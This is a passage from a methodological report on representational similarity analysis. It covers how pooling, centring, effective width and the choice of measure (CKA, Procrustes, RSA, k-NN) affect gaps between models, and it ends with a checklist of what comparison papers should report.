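It is 0.08 in the first case, −0.08 in the second and 0 when the effects of the two settings add up. The visual-cortex result resembled the first case, since it appeared only when the voxels had a shared profile and the network's units were uncentred.

A multiverse analysis covers every combination of settings. *Mapping the Multiverse of Latent Representations* (2024) defines a multiverse as a set of compatible choices about the algorithm, its implementation and the data, where each combination produces one model. For a similarity comparison, the analyst adds the choices made after training. For example, three readout points, two pooling rules, four scalings and three measures give 72 combinations.

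Some combinations of settings must give identical results, so comparing them is a way to check the code. Leutenegger checked that centring left his Euclidean RDMs unchanged. To estimate uncertainty, he resampled the photographs with replacement 1,000 times and calculated the gap between the networks' scores in each resample. This is more precise than comparing a separate interval for each network, because an unusual set of photographs tends to move both scores in the same direction.

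The analyst should also express every effect in the same unit. When Khaous and Wisniewski converted their effects into changes in a single gap, two settings swapped places in the ranking by importance. One of them had mainly affected the spread between models rather than the gap.

If a gap keeps its sign in all 72 combinations, the sign doesn't depend on the options in the list. It may still depend on something all the combinations share, such as the inputs. If the sign changes, counting the combinations on each side doesn't show which sign is correct, because some combinations may be unsuitable for testing the claim.

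### Removing the suspected cause

An analyst who suspects that a shared mean, a few large units or text length causes the gap between models can remove that factor and recalculate the gap. Removing it from the models and the reference separately shows which of them it acts through. For example, if a few large units in model A cause the gap, removing them from A alone should close it.

For a shared mean, Leutenegger also split each response pattern into two parts. Let $\tilde x_i$ be the pattern for input $i$ after subtracting the mean of its own entries, and let $u$ be the direction of the average pattern, with length 1. Then

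$$p_i = \langle \tilde x_i, u\rangle, \qquad r_i = \tilde x_i - p_i u$$

He compared the network and the brain using the full patterns, the remainders $r_i$ alone, and the differences $|p_i - p_j|$ alone. A gap that appears in the comparison of differences but not in the comparison of remainders comes from the direction of the shared profile. Centring subtracts the same vector from every input. Taking the remainder removes more, because it also discards any real differences between inputs along $u$.

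Removing almost anything changes a score a little, so the analyst should also remove randomly chosen units or directions whose variance is similar to that of the suspected component. If random removal closes the gap just as well, that component has no special role.

Even when only the suspected component accounts for the difference, it may be a real part of what the network computes, and its share of the variance is a poor guide to whether it is. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report the value of one input, an easy task, and whether the sum of four others was odd, a harder one. The networks learned both tasks perfectly, but the easy task took up far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. When the researchers kept only the first two principal components, accuracy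 stayed perfect on the easy task and fell to chance on the hard one.

If the gap stays after the removal, the measure may be insensitive to that component. Ding and colleagues deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest. They noted when the distance from the original layer exceeded the distance between two seeds, and how well a linear classifier could then recognise a sentence's sentiment.

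| Measure | Share of components deleted | Classifier accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

Accuracy was 80% with all the components, and guessing would give 50%. Linear CKA therefore detected the damage only after most of the useful information had been removed.

### Trivial descriptors

A simple description of the inputs can score about as high as a network. For example, brightness alone matched V1 about as well as the untrained network did. When this happens, the network's score is no evidence that learned features matter, though the network may still compute those features and a gap between two networks may still be real. When the simple description scores much lower, the analyst has ruled out only that description as the explanation.

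It therefore helps to try several input features. Leutenegger used brightness, contrast, raw pixels and a bank of filters that respond to edges at four orientations and three scales. For texts, token count is an obvious candidate.

Testing a descriptor that contains no information gives the baseline score. In Leutenegger's ridge readout, a model that always predicted the average response to the training images scored −0.092, not 0. When the held-out images have high responses, the average response to the training images is low, so predictions and responses tend to move in opposite directions. A score of 0 would therefore have been better than that of an uninformative model.

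### Measures with other invariances

When two measures disagree about a gap, their invariances suggest where to look.

| Pattern | Likely explanation | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Gap under linear CKA but not CCA | The same directions have different variances | Compare the variances of the principal components |
| Gap under Euclidean but not cosine distance | Activation vectors differ in length | Compare the lengths alone |
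| Gap under cosine distance that centring removes | A shared mean | Centre one system at a time |
| Gap under unscaled Procrustes distance only | The activations differ in overall size | Compare the norms of the matrices |
| Gap under linear CKA but not mutual k-NN | Distant pairs or a few extreme inputs | Leave out the extreme inputs and vary k |

CCA is useful here only with many more inputs than units.

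Ding and colleagues show why Procrustes distance and CKA can disagree. Suppose two representations have the same principal directions, with singular values $a_i$ and $b_i$. Then

$$d_P^2 = \sum_i (a_i-b_i)^2, \qquad \mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_i a_i^2b_i^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^4\,\sum_i b_i^4}}$$

If two representations have singular values of (3, 1, 1) and (3, 1, 0), the second has lost a direction, but their CKA is still 0.994. Their squared Procrustes distance, after scaling both to unit norm, is 0.093 out of a possible 2. As a share of each measure's range, that is almost eight times CKA's drop from 1.

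Agreement between measures is weaker evidence if the measures share the same invariances. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained 20 networks to recognise handwritten digits in the usual way and 20 with an added objective that made units specialise in particular digits. The specialised networks were as similar to the normally trained networks as the normally trained networks were to each other, with a CKA of 0.976 in both cases and no significant difference under RSA or a Procrustes score. But the specialised networks were slightly worse at recognising heavily blurred digits (28.2% against 31.8%), and their connections were organised more by digit.

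All three measures compare how the networks arrange the inputs, so none is suited to detecting how computation is divided among units. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) also treats similarity as multidimensional. To check whether a result is robust, an analyst should choose a second measure that could plausibly have given a different result.

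### Agreement with function

The tests so far compare representations only with each other, but researchers can also check whether differences in a similarity score match differences in what networks can do. Ding and colleagues built the first benchmark of this kind, with 30,480 examples. They collected representations that differed in seed, layer or deleted components, and used the one with the highest accuracy on a task as the reference. They then correlated each representation's distance from the reference with its shortfall in accuracy.

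| What varied | Accuracy on | Procrustes | Linear CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer, text | Question answering | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Seed and layer, text | Sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted components, text | Sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed, text | Sentences that defeat a word-overlap shortcut | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Both training seeds, text | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
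| Both training seeds, text | Numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Seed, images | Corrupted pictures | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

Procrustes distance was never far behind the best measure on the first four tests, but no measure did well on the last three. The test in the fourth row also complicates the seed control, because a measured difference between seeds may be real. The 100 networks in that test differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, but their accuracy on the difficult sentences ranged from 0 to nearly 60%.

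The 2025 benchmark ReSi is broader, with 14 architectures and seven data sets covering graphs, language and images. Two of its six tests check whether similarity tracks differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. Three more check whether a measure can separate groups of models that Klabunde and colleagues trained with different amounts of label noise, shortcuts in the data or data augmentation. The last checks whether the measure rates layers as less similar the further apart they are.

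None of the 24 measures was best everywhere. Linear CKA separated the shortcut groups perfectly for one image network but scored only 0.38 out of 1 for BERT. Klabunde and colleagues recommend linear CKA or distance correlation for language models, a neighbour-overlap score for vision models and neighbour-based measures for graphs. Apart from the layer test, they used only last-layer representations, and they did not vary the preprocessing systematically. Their recommendations may therefore not hold for other readout points or scalings.

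Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, compared 19 vision models on 17 sets of pictures. For each measure, they correlated the similarity between models' representations with the similarity between the models' classification behaviour. The average correlation was 0.70 for Procrustes, 0.64 for linear CKA, 0.52 for RSA, 0.26 for a ridge readout and 0.19 for CCA.

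This ranking may depend partly on the untrained networks in the set, which behave very differently from the trained ones. Procrustes separated the two groups far better than the ridge readout or CCA did. Repeating the analysis with only trained networks would show whether the ranking holds for the comparisons researchers usually make.

### Changing CKA without changing behaviour

A functional benchmark gives an average, so individual scores can still be badly wrong. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, derived how far linear CKA falls when some inputs move. Take a centred representation, keep a share $\rho$ of the inputs in place (the set $S$) and move all the others a distance $c$ in one direction. As $c$ grows, the CKA between the old and new versions approaches

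$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\mathrm{mean}_{S}(x)\|^2}{\mathrm{mean}\,\|x\|^2}\cdot\sqrt{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is the participation ratio of the original. After a large move, nearly all the variance lies along a direction that records only whether an input moved. Moving one input away from the rest has the same effect as moving the rest away from it, because CKA ignores a shift common to all inputs. For one input of typical length among 10,000, with a participation ratio of 100, the limit is about 0.001.

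Shifting a representation need not affect what the network can do. In one test, researchers shifted part of a network's last hidden layer in a direction that kept the classes separable. CKA between the two versions fell to almost 0, although the same linear classifier still classified over 90% of the images correctly in both.

They then retrained an image classifier to keep its outputs while changing the CKA between its layers. Accuracy fell from 85.9% to 85.5% when they made all layers look alike, and to 85.4% when they made them look as different as possible. They also made the map of CKA scores resemble a Christmas tree. In a network five times the usual width, they removed the block pattern, and accuracy fell only from 93.7% to 93.2%. In a retrained classifier, they found that some images of one class had moved far away from the rest, much as in the derivation.

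Davari and colleagues deliberately trained networks to produce these results, and they acknowledge that many applications may never involve such changes. The experiments show that CKA need not track accuracy, but they don't show how often it fails to do so in practice. Davari and colleagues advise using several measures and relating each result to the kind of similarity it describes.

Braun and colleagues explain why a network's hidden activations can change while its outputs stay the same. In a network with two linear layers, the hidden activations are $W_1x$ and the output is $W_2W_1x$. Replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$, for any invertible $Q$, leaves every output the same. However, the inner product between two inputs' hidden activations can change, from $x^\top W_1^\top W_1x'$ to $x^\top W_1^\top Q^\top QW_1x'$. In a nonlinear network, they arranged the hidden activations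 of 1,024 digit images into a picture of two elephants without changing any predicted class in the training set.

Trained networks may vary much less than this freedom allows. Braun and colleagues also prove that the linear networks most robust to noise in their weights all have the same table of inner products, which the training data determine. If training favours such solutions, independently trained networks will tend to look alike.

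Ordinary training can make similar computations look different, even when nobody manipulates the representations. Lampinen and colleagues found that, under RSA, two networks computing the same kind of hard feature could look less similar to each other than either did to a network computing only easy features.

In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) use a stricter definition of representational similarity, based on the task of reconstructing the input. They prove that representations similar in this sense are also similar on every task whose answer the input determines. The reverse does not hold, because two networks can solve a task equally well while discarding different irrelevant details. A high CKA does not meet this definition, so it does not guarantee similarity on those tasks.

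### Diagnosing a gap of 0.08

Suppose an analyst compares models A and C with a reference network B on 1,001 pictures. A and B are convolutional networks with 2,048 channels, and the analyst flattens their feature maps. C is a transformer with 768 units per patch, and the analyst averages its patches. Linear CKA with B is 0.48 for A and 0.40 for C. The numbers in this example are invented.

The analyst starts with comparisons whose answers are known. Each network scores 1 against itself, but C's flattened representation scores only 0.75 against its averaged one, so pooling alone could matter. When the analyst repeats the comparison with five seeds of A and C, the gap typically varies by about 0.02.

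The next factor to test is effective width, measured by the participation ratio, which is 160 for A, 90 for B and 40 for C. The average scores after shuffling the pictures are therefore $\sqrt{160\times90}/1000 = 0.12$ for A and $\sqrt{40\times90}/1000 = 0.06$ for C. Debiased CKA removes the advantage this gives A and reduces the gap between A and C to 0.05.

The analyst then uses the same pooling for all three networks:

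| Pooling | Measure | A with B | C with B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B flattened, C averaged | Linear CKA | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| A and B flattened, C averaged | Debiased CKA | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| All flattened | Linear CKA | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| All flattened | Debiased CKA | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| All averaged | Debiased CKA | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.01 |

With matched pooling, the gap is smaller than the variation between seeds. The pooling mismatch was therefore a confound, and the analyst has no evidence that A is closer to B than C is. This does not show that A and C are equally close to B, which would require more seeds and a stated margin.

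The split of the gap into 0.03 from width and 0.04 from pooling depends on the order of the tests, because flattening C also raises its effective width to about 150. If the analyst had matched the pooling first, that step would have removed 0.07 on its own, and debiasing would then have changed nothing.

If the gap had been 0.05 with all maps flattened and 0.01 with all maps averaged, it would have suggested that A and B share something about where things are in a picture. The analyst could then have reported a difference, with the pooling rule as part of the claim.

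If the gap had stayed at 0.05 under both rules, the next possible causes to test would be a few large units or extreme pictures. The analyst would remove them from one network at a time and check whether mutual k-NN shows the same gap. Suppose that removing five units from A closes the gap. If fixing those units at their average values inside A also changes its predictions, reducing their influence by standardising would hide a real difference between the models.

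## What a comparison must report

The analyst in the last example could trace the gap to pooling because they knew every setting. Readers of a published comparison know only the settings the paper reports. If one is missing, they may be unable to tell whether a difference comes from the models or from the processing.

### The list

Each entry applies to every system in the comparison, because the settings often differ between systems.

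| What to state | What a reader cannot judge without it |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint (the saved weights), its revision and the number of training runs | Which network the result describes, and whether another run would give the same result |
| Evaluation or training mode, and the source of batch-normalisation statistics | Whether an image's activations depend on its batch, and whether an untrained network is a fair control |
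| Numerical precision | Whether rounding decides the order of the smallest distances |
| Input size, resizing and cropping; for text, the prompt and any cut-off | Whether the systems received the same content |
| The inputs, their number, the rule for excluding any, and their grouping into rows | Which inputs the claim covers |
| Layer, readout point, selection rule and number of layer pairs searched | Which stage of processing the claim covers, and how far the search raised the score |
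| Pooling on each side, including class, start, end and padding tokens | Whether the gap comes from pooling |
| Text lengths in tokens | Whether length alone could make the texts look alike |
| Number of units after pooling, and effective width | How high the score would be by chance |
| Every centring, scaling and clipping step, in order, with the inputs used to estimate it | Whether a shared mean or a few large units decide the score |
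| Measure, distance, estimator and code version | Whether the score is comparable with one from another paper |
| Chance baseline and method of shuffling; for brain data, also the highest score that noise allows | Whether the score is high or low |
| Uncertainty, and what it is taken over | Whether the gap would survive new inputs, training runs or people |

Padding tokens are easy to overlook. Software usually processes texts in batches and adds empty tokens to the shorter ones to make their lengths equal. If a 10-token caption shares a batch with a 40-token one, an average over all 40 positions includes 30 padding tokens. Reading "the last token" can also return padding instead of a word. Start tokens can distort averages too, because language models often have massive activations there. Suppose a unit has a value of 1,000 at the start token and 0 elsewhere. Its mean is 100 in a 10-token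 text and 10 in a 100-token text, so the mean depends only on text length.

The list includes precision and revisions because Khaous and Wisniewski found mistakes with both in their own work. They had computed cosine distances in single precision, which keeps about seven digits. In some networks, the vectors were so nearly parallel that the smallest distances were around one millionth, and rounding errors determined their order. Recomputing in double precision changed one RSA score from 0.794 to 0.891, but no conclusion changed. The computer also held two revisions of six of their 11 checkpoints from a public site, and the stored results don't record which revision they had used.

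The name of a measure is often not enough to identify it. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (Cloos, Yang and Cueva, 2024) found 12 versions of CKA in the code that accompanied five papers. The versions differ in how they compare inputs, how they estimate the terms of the formula and whether they convert the result into an angle. They can give very different scores on the same data, and no simple rescaling turns one version's scores into another's. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) warns that "CKA" is ambiguous unless a paper names the estimator.

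A comparison must also report what the analyst resampled to compute an interval, because the interval covers only those sources of variation. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) recommends resampling inputs and units together when the units are a sample, such as the neurons recorded in an experiment. For a complete network layer, resampling the inputs is enough, but the interval then doesn't cover variation between training runs.

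### Three duties

Some settings only need to be stated. Readers can look up the checkpoint and code version, and they can work out how much the stated number of units and text lengths might matter. Evaluation mode also only needs to be stated, because it is normally the right choice for a trained network.

Other settings are known to change rankings or trends, so the analyst should also try the alternatives and report the results.

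| Setting | Alternatives to try | Study in which the choice mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Image positions | Keep them all, or average them | Baghel and colleagues |
| Text tokens | Caption or generated reply | Schnaus and colleagues |
| Centring and distance | Centred or raw units; correlation or Euclidean distance | Leutenegger |
| Kind of measure | All pairs of inputs, or near neighbours | Gröger and colleagues |
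| Inputs | Other subsets and exclusion thresholds | Khaous and Wisniewski |

The analyst should fix some choices before seeing any scores, because several options are defensible and the scores could influence the decision. These choices include the rule for selecting layers, the number of neighbours, the list of models and the combination of settings that counts as the main analysis. If an analyst tries ten independent settings, each with a 5% chance of producing a false difference, the chance of at least one false difference is about 40%. The analyst should still try alternatives, but fixing the main analysis in advance lets readers know that it wasn't chosen for its result.

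Late in their project, Khaous and Wisniewski noticed that the group they had called self-supervised included two models trained on labelled data. They kept the group unchanged because they had already listed its members in their plan and seen the results.

A plan is more convincing if outsiders can date it. Two of the ten predictions in that project have no external record, because the plan that contained them was not under version control. Leutenegger wrote his plan for the ridge analysis in August 2026 but put it under version control only in October, so the evidence for its date is the timestamps in his own files. A public registry, or a public repository that records the time of each change, avoids this doubt.

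### A complete record

In this invented example, the claim is that language model P is more similar than language model R to vision model V.

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints | Name and revision of each; one training run per model |
| Mode and precision | Evaluation mode, no batch normalisation; similarities in double precision |
| Input preparation | Photographs resized and cropped to 224 pixels; captions complete, with no prompt |
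| Inputs | 2,501 photographs drawn at random from a named collection, one caption each; no exclusions or grouping; identifiers published |
| Layers | Residual stream after each block; best pair on 500 photographs, out of 864 pairs for P and 576 for R; scores from the other 2,001 |
| Layers selected | P 22, R 15, V 18 in both cases |
| Pooling | V: mean of patches, without the class token. P and R: mean of caption tokens, without start or padding tokens |
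| Text lengths | 8 to 60 tokens; mean 21 for P and 23 for R |
| Units | P 4,096, R 1,024, V 1,024; effective widths after scaling 500, 120 and 200 |
| Centring and scaling | Each unit standardised over the 2,001 photographs; no clipping |
| Measure | Linear CKA, debiased; package and version |
| Chance baseline | 200 shuffles of the captions: mean 0.000, 95% of scores at or below 0.001 |
| Result | P 0.31, R 0.24, gap 0.07 |
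| Uncertainty | 95% interval for the gap 0.05 to 0.09, from resampling photographs |
| Alternatives | Last caption token, or centring without scaling: P ahead each time. Mutual k-NN: gap 0.003, interval −0.004 to 0.010 |
| Fixed in advance | All settings of the main analysis, in a dated public file |

The record supports the claim that, over all pairs of photographs, this version of P is more similar to V than this version of R is, but there is no clear difference in near neighbours. It doesn't show that retraining P and R would give the same result.

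Now suppose that the paper calls the measure just "linear CKA" and leaves out the chance baseline. One reader assumes the debiased version and draws the conclusion above. Another assumes ordinary CKA and estimates the baselines from the effective widths:

$$\frac{\sqrt{500\times200}}{2000}=0.16 \ \text{ for P}, \qquad \frac{\sqrt{120\times200}}{2000}=0.08 \ \text{ for R}$$

Correcting for this bias would give both models a score of about 0.18. The second reader therefore concludes that P scored higher only because its variance is spread over more directions, and thinks the mutual k-NN result confirms this. Both readers have reasoned correctly from what the paper states. Restoring either entry would settle the question, because ordinary CKA could not have a baseline of zero here.

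### Where the recommendations conflict

Recent studies disagree most about CKA. Mitra and Kumar recommend linear CKA or the RV coefficient whenever text lengths vary. They also recommend token counts, length-matched baselines and more than one measure. But using ordinary CKA to avoid a length effect may introduce the width effect that Gröger and colleagues found, especially when there are as few rows as in Mitra and Kumar's single-sentence comparisons.

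Other studies keep CKA but change the estimator. Wang and colleagues use debiased CKA as their main measure and check the trends with mutual k-NN. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) examines methods that use CKA to test whether one language model derives from another. It finds that they inherit the ordinary estimator's bias, which could make unrelated models look like copies. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) uses a rank-based measure instead, partly because of the same bias.

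Xiong and colleagues go further and show that neither CKA nor squared Procrustes distance has an unbiased estimator. They study the squared distance between the two centred tables of inner products, which does have one. For $M$ inputs and $N_X$ and $N_Y$ sampled units, they prove that the variance of the estimate is at most proportional to

$$\mathrm{CKD}^2\,\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2, \qquad \varepsilon=\frac1M+\frac1{N_X}+\frac1{N_Y}$$

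where CKD is the true distance. With 1,000 inputs and 200 neurons from each system, $\varepsilon$ is 0.011, and doubling the inputs lowers it only to 0.0105. Readers therefore need all three numbers to judge precision. They also need to know the scaling, because multiplying one system's activations by a constant changes this distance but not CKA. Xiong and colleagues say that they are not arguing for their measure over others in general.

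Xiong and colleagues also criticise finding a zero point by resampling, citing Gröger and colleagues as an example, because it does not correct for biased sampling of inputs or neurons. But the two methods serve different purposes. Shuffling the inputs tests whether two systems are unrelated, whereas a distance of zero means that their tables of inner products are identical. Xiong and colleagues themselves suggest permutation tests when the distance is close to zero, where their bootstrap becomes unreliable.

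The evidence does not support using one default measure for every claim. An analyst who applies CKA to complete layers should use the debiased version with a shuffled baseline, and add a neighbour-based measure if the claim is about similarity in general.

Studies also disagree about how to interpret conflicting results from different measures. Mitra and Kumar advise treating a result that holds under cosine similarity but vanishes under CKA as an artefact. Leutenegger argues that a changed ranking shows that the choice of measure matters, not that either analysis is invalid. His view is safer, because calling a result an artefact requires evidence that something else, such as text length, caused it.

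Khaous and Wisniewski recommend comparing models at matched layer depth or saying that the depths were not matched. Gröger and colleagues allow a search across layers but calibrate the highest score. Which approach is better depends on the claim being made.

Several of Leutenegger's recommendations have no competing alternative. He advises repeating a ranking on a second data set, reporting the maximum share of the brain data that any model could explain, and testing simple image properties as a baseline. For public leaderboards, he suggests using one fixed procedure for the official score and publishing alongside it how the leading models rank under other normalisations.

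### What papers report in practice

The best evidence on reporting comes from brain imaging. *Most brain imaging papers fail to provide enough methodological detail* (Jarrett, 2012) describes Joshua Carp's survey of 241 papers published from 2007 to 2011, which covered 179 methodological decisions. Over a third of the papers left out basic facts about the trials, such as their number and duration. Only 21.6% gave their criteria for discarding data because of head movement. Of the 59% that reported a formal correction for multiple comparisons, nearly a third did not name the method. *On the Plurality of (Methodological) Worlds* (Carp, 2012) reports 207 combinations of design and analysis steps in these papers, probably an underestimate because so many steps went unreported.

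Many fMRI papers still omitted recommended details after Poldrack, Fletcher and colleagues (2008) published a checklist in *Guidelines for reporting an fMRI study*. *The Reporting of Observational Clinical Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging Studies* checked 100 papers from 2010 and 2011 against 83 items adapted from that checklist, and the median paper reported 51% of them.

Unreported choices matter because they can change results. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues gave 70 teams the same brain scans and nine hypotheses to test. No two teams used the same workflow. For each of five hypotheses, between 22% and 37% of the teams answered yes and the rest answered no, according to figures in *The Failure of Blobology*. Analysts do sometimes agree. In *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis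 pipelines, and researcher experience*, 38 groups or individuals analysed the same data from a method that measures brain activity with light. At least 80% of them agreed on five of seven hypotheses about group averages.

Two audits of machine-learning papers on neighbouring topics found that reporting was often incomplete. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (2026) examined 62 papers on running transformers without revealing private data. Only one reported enough for a clean comparison of speed with other papers, while 43 reported part of what was necessary and 18 reported too little. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) reviewed 143 papers and found all three details under review for only 21% of the data sets.

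No similar audit of representation comparisons appears to exist. Khaous and Wisniewski say that papers almost never report how inputs were chosen and grouped, but did not count how many do. The closest work is a study by Cloos and colleagues, which covers CKA code rather than what papers state.

### The cost of full reporting

Most of these entries add only a line of text and take little extra time or computing. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) reports its number of inputs (25,000), layer widths, CKA estimator and the result of a shuffled control (at most 0.00054) in one paragraph. Cloos and colleagues identify a version of CKA with a single short name. A full record fits in an appendix or a small file.

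Omitting information can create more work later. Khaous and Wisniewski did not store which stretch of audio each vector came from, so they could test the duration threshold on only 8 of their 27 representations. Testing the other 19 would take about three days on a graphics processor, whereas storing the labels at the start would have required almost no extra work.

Trying alternatives takes more work, but many reuse activations the analyst has already recorded. In 2012, Carp ran 6,912 versions of an analysis on one set of brain scans. Leutenegger, an independent researcher, used the language model Claude to help write and run his code. For his six ImageNet architectures, he calculated scores for all 36 combinations of settings, but calculated intervals for only four of those combinations to save computing time.

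The objection is strongest for alternatives that require new training runs, since few groups can afford to retrain a large language model. Those that can't should state that they tested one run and limit the claim to that checkpoint.

A complete record can still contain errors. Khaous and Wisniewski's test suite passed because it found no tests to run. They add to their checklist that a control should fail when it cannot check anything.
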